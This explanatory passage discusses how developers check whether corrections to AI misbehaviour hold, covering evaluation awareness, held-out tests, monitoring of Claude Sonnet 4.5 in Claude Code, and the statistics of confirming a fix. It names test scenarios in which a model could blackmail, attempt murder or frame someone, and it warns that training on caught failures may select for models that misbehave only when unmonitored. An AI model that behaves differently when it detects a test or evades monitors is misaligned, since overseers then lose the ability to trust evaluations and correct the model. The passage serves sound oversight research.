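Internal measurements only partly resolve the ambiguity. While training Claude Opus 4.5, which mentions tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic saw no substantial increase in features of the model's activations related to evaluation awareness. But features related to storytelling grew stronger on several alignment tests. Anthropic is unsure what this means, but suggests the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories.

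### Tests that stay out of training

A held-out test, which the developer never uses for training, can show whether a correction reaches new material. The conclusions it supports depend on how it differs from the training tests. If the developer trains the eight-prompt model on prompts 4 and 6 and holds back 5 and 7, refusals on the held-back prompts show that the correction reached new requests. But if all four prompts look like tests, those refusals are not evidence about how the model behaves in deployment. A more useful held-out set would also change the context signal, for example by having the model write new replies in real conversations.

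Rewording old scenarios is a poor substitute for writing new ones. Anthropic had a test suite built from three core scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised all three, so Anthropic did not report full results and said it did not trust the suite to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind. A held-out set also loses its value if the developer keeps choosing whichever retraining method does best on it, because its results then influence how the model is trained.

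Testing before training is finished can help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends searching for bad behaviour during training, because behaviour that was detectable then may be undetectable in the released model. Anthropic had a version of this problem with Sonnet 4.5. It wanted to study what distinguished good from bad behaviour when the model did not mention a test, but the final version produced too few such runs, so Anthropic had to use an earlier one.

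Redwood Research adds that training and testing may not fail independently. If training has left a model misaligned, tests may also be less reliable on that model. A developer who treats training and testing as independent safeguards would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

### Reports from real use

Real use is the most direct check on whether a correction has held. During internal trials of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had another model monitor about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions in Claude Code. The monitor very rarely found security-sensitive actions, such as pushing a change that nobody had explicitly requested, and Sonnet 4.5 did not try to hide the ones it caught. On most of the dimensions it studied, Anthropic found no significant disagreement between late training, tests and trial use. This is good evidence about ordinary engineering work, but that work seldom includes the temptations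 found in the honeypots.

Confirming a correction this way takes a lot of traffic. If a failure occurred once in 10,000 conversations before retraining, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 100,000.

Real failures can become less useful once a developer trains on them. If the developer recreates an incident as an obviously artificial test and trains on that, the correction again applies directly only to the test threshold. Training on the original conversation avoids this, but the developer still has only the failures that someone caught. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that turning caught failures into new evaluations may continually select for models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them. The loop could then end with a model whose only remaining failures are ones the monitor cannot catch.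 A second monitor would provide an independent check, but only if the developer never trained on the failures it found.
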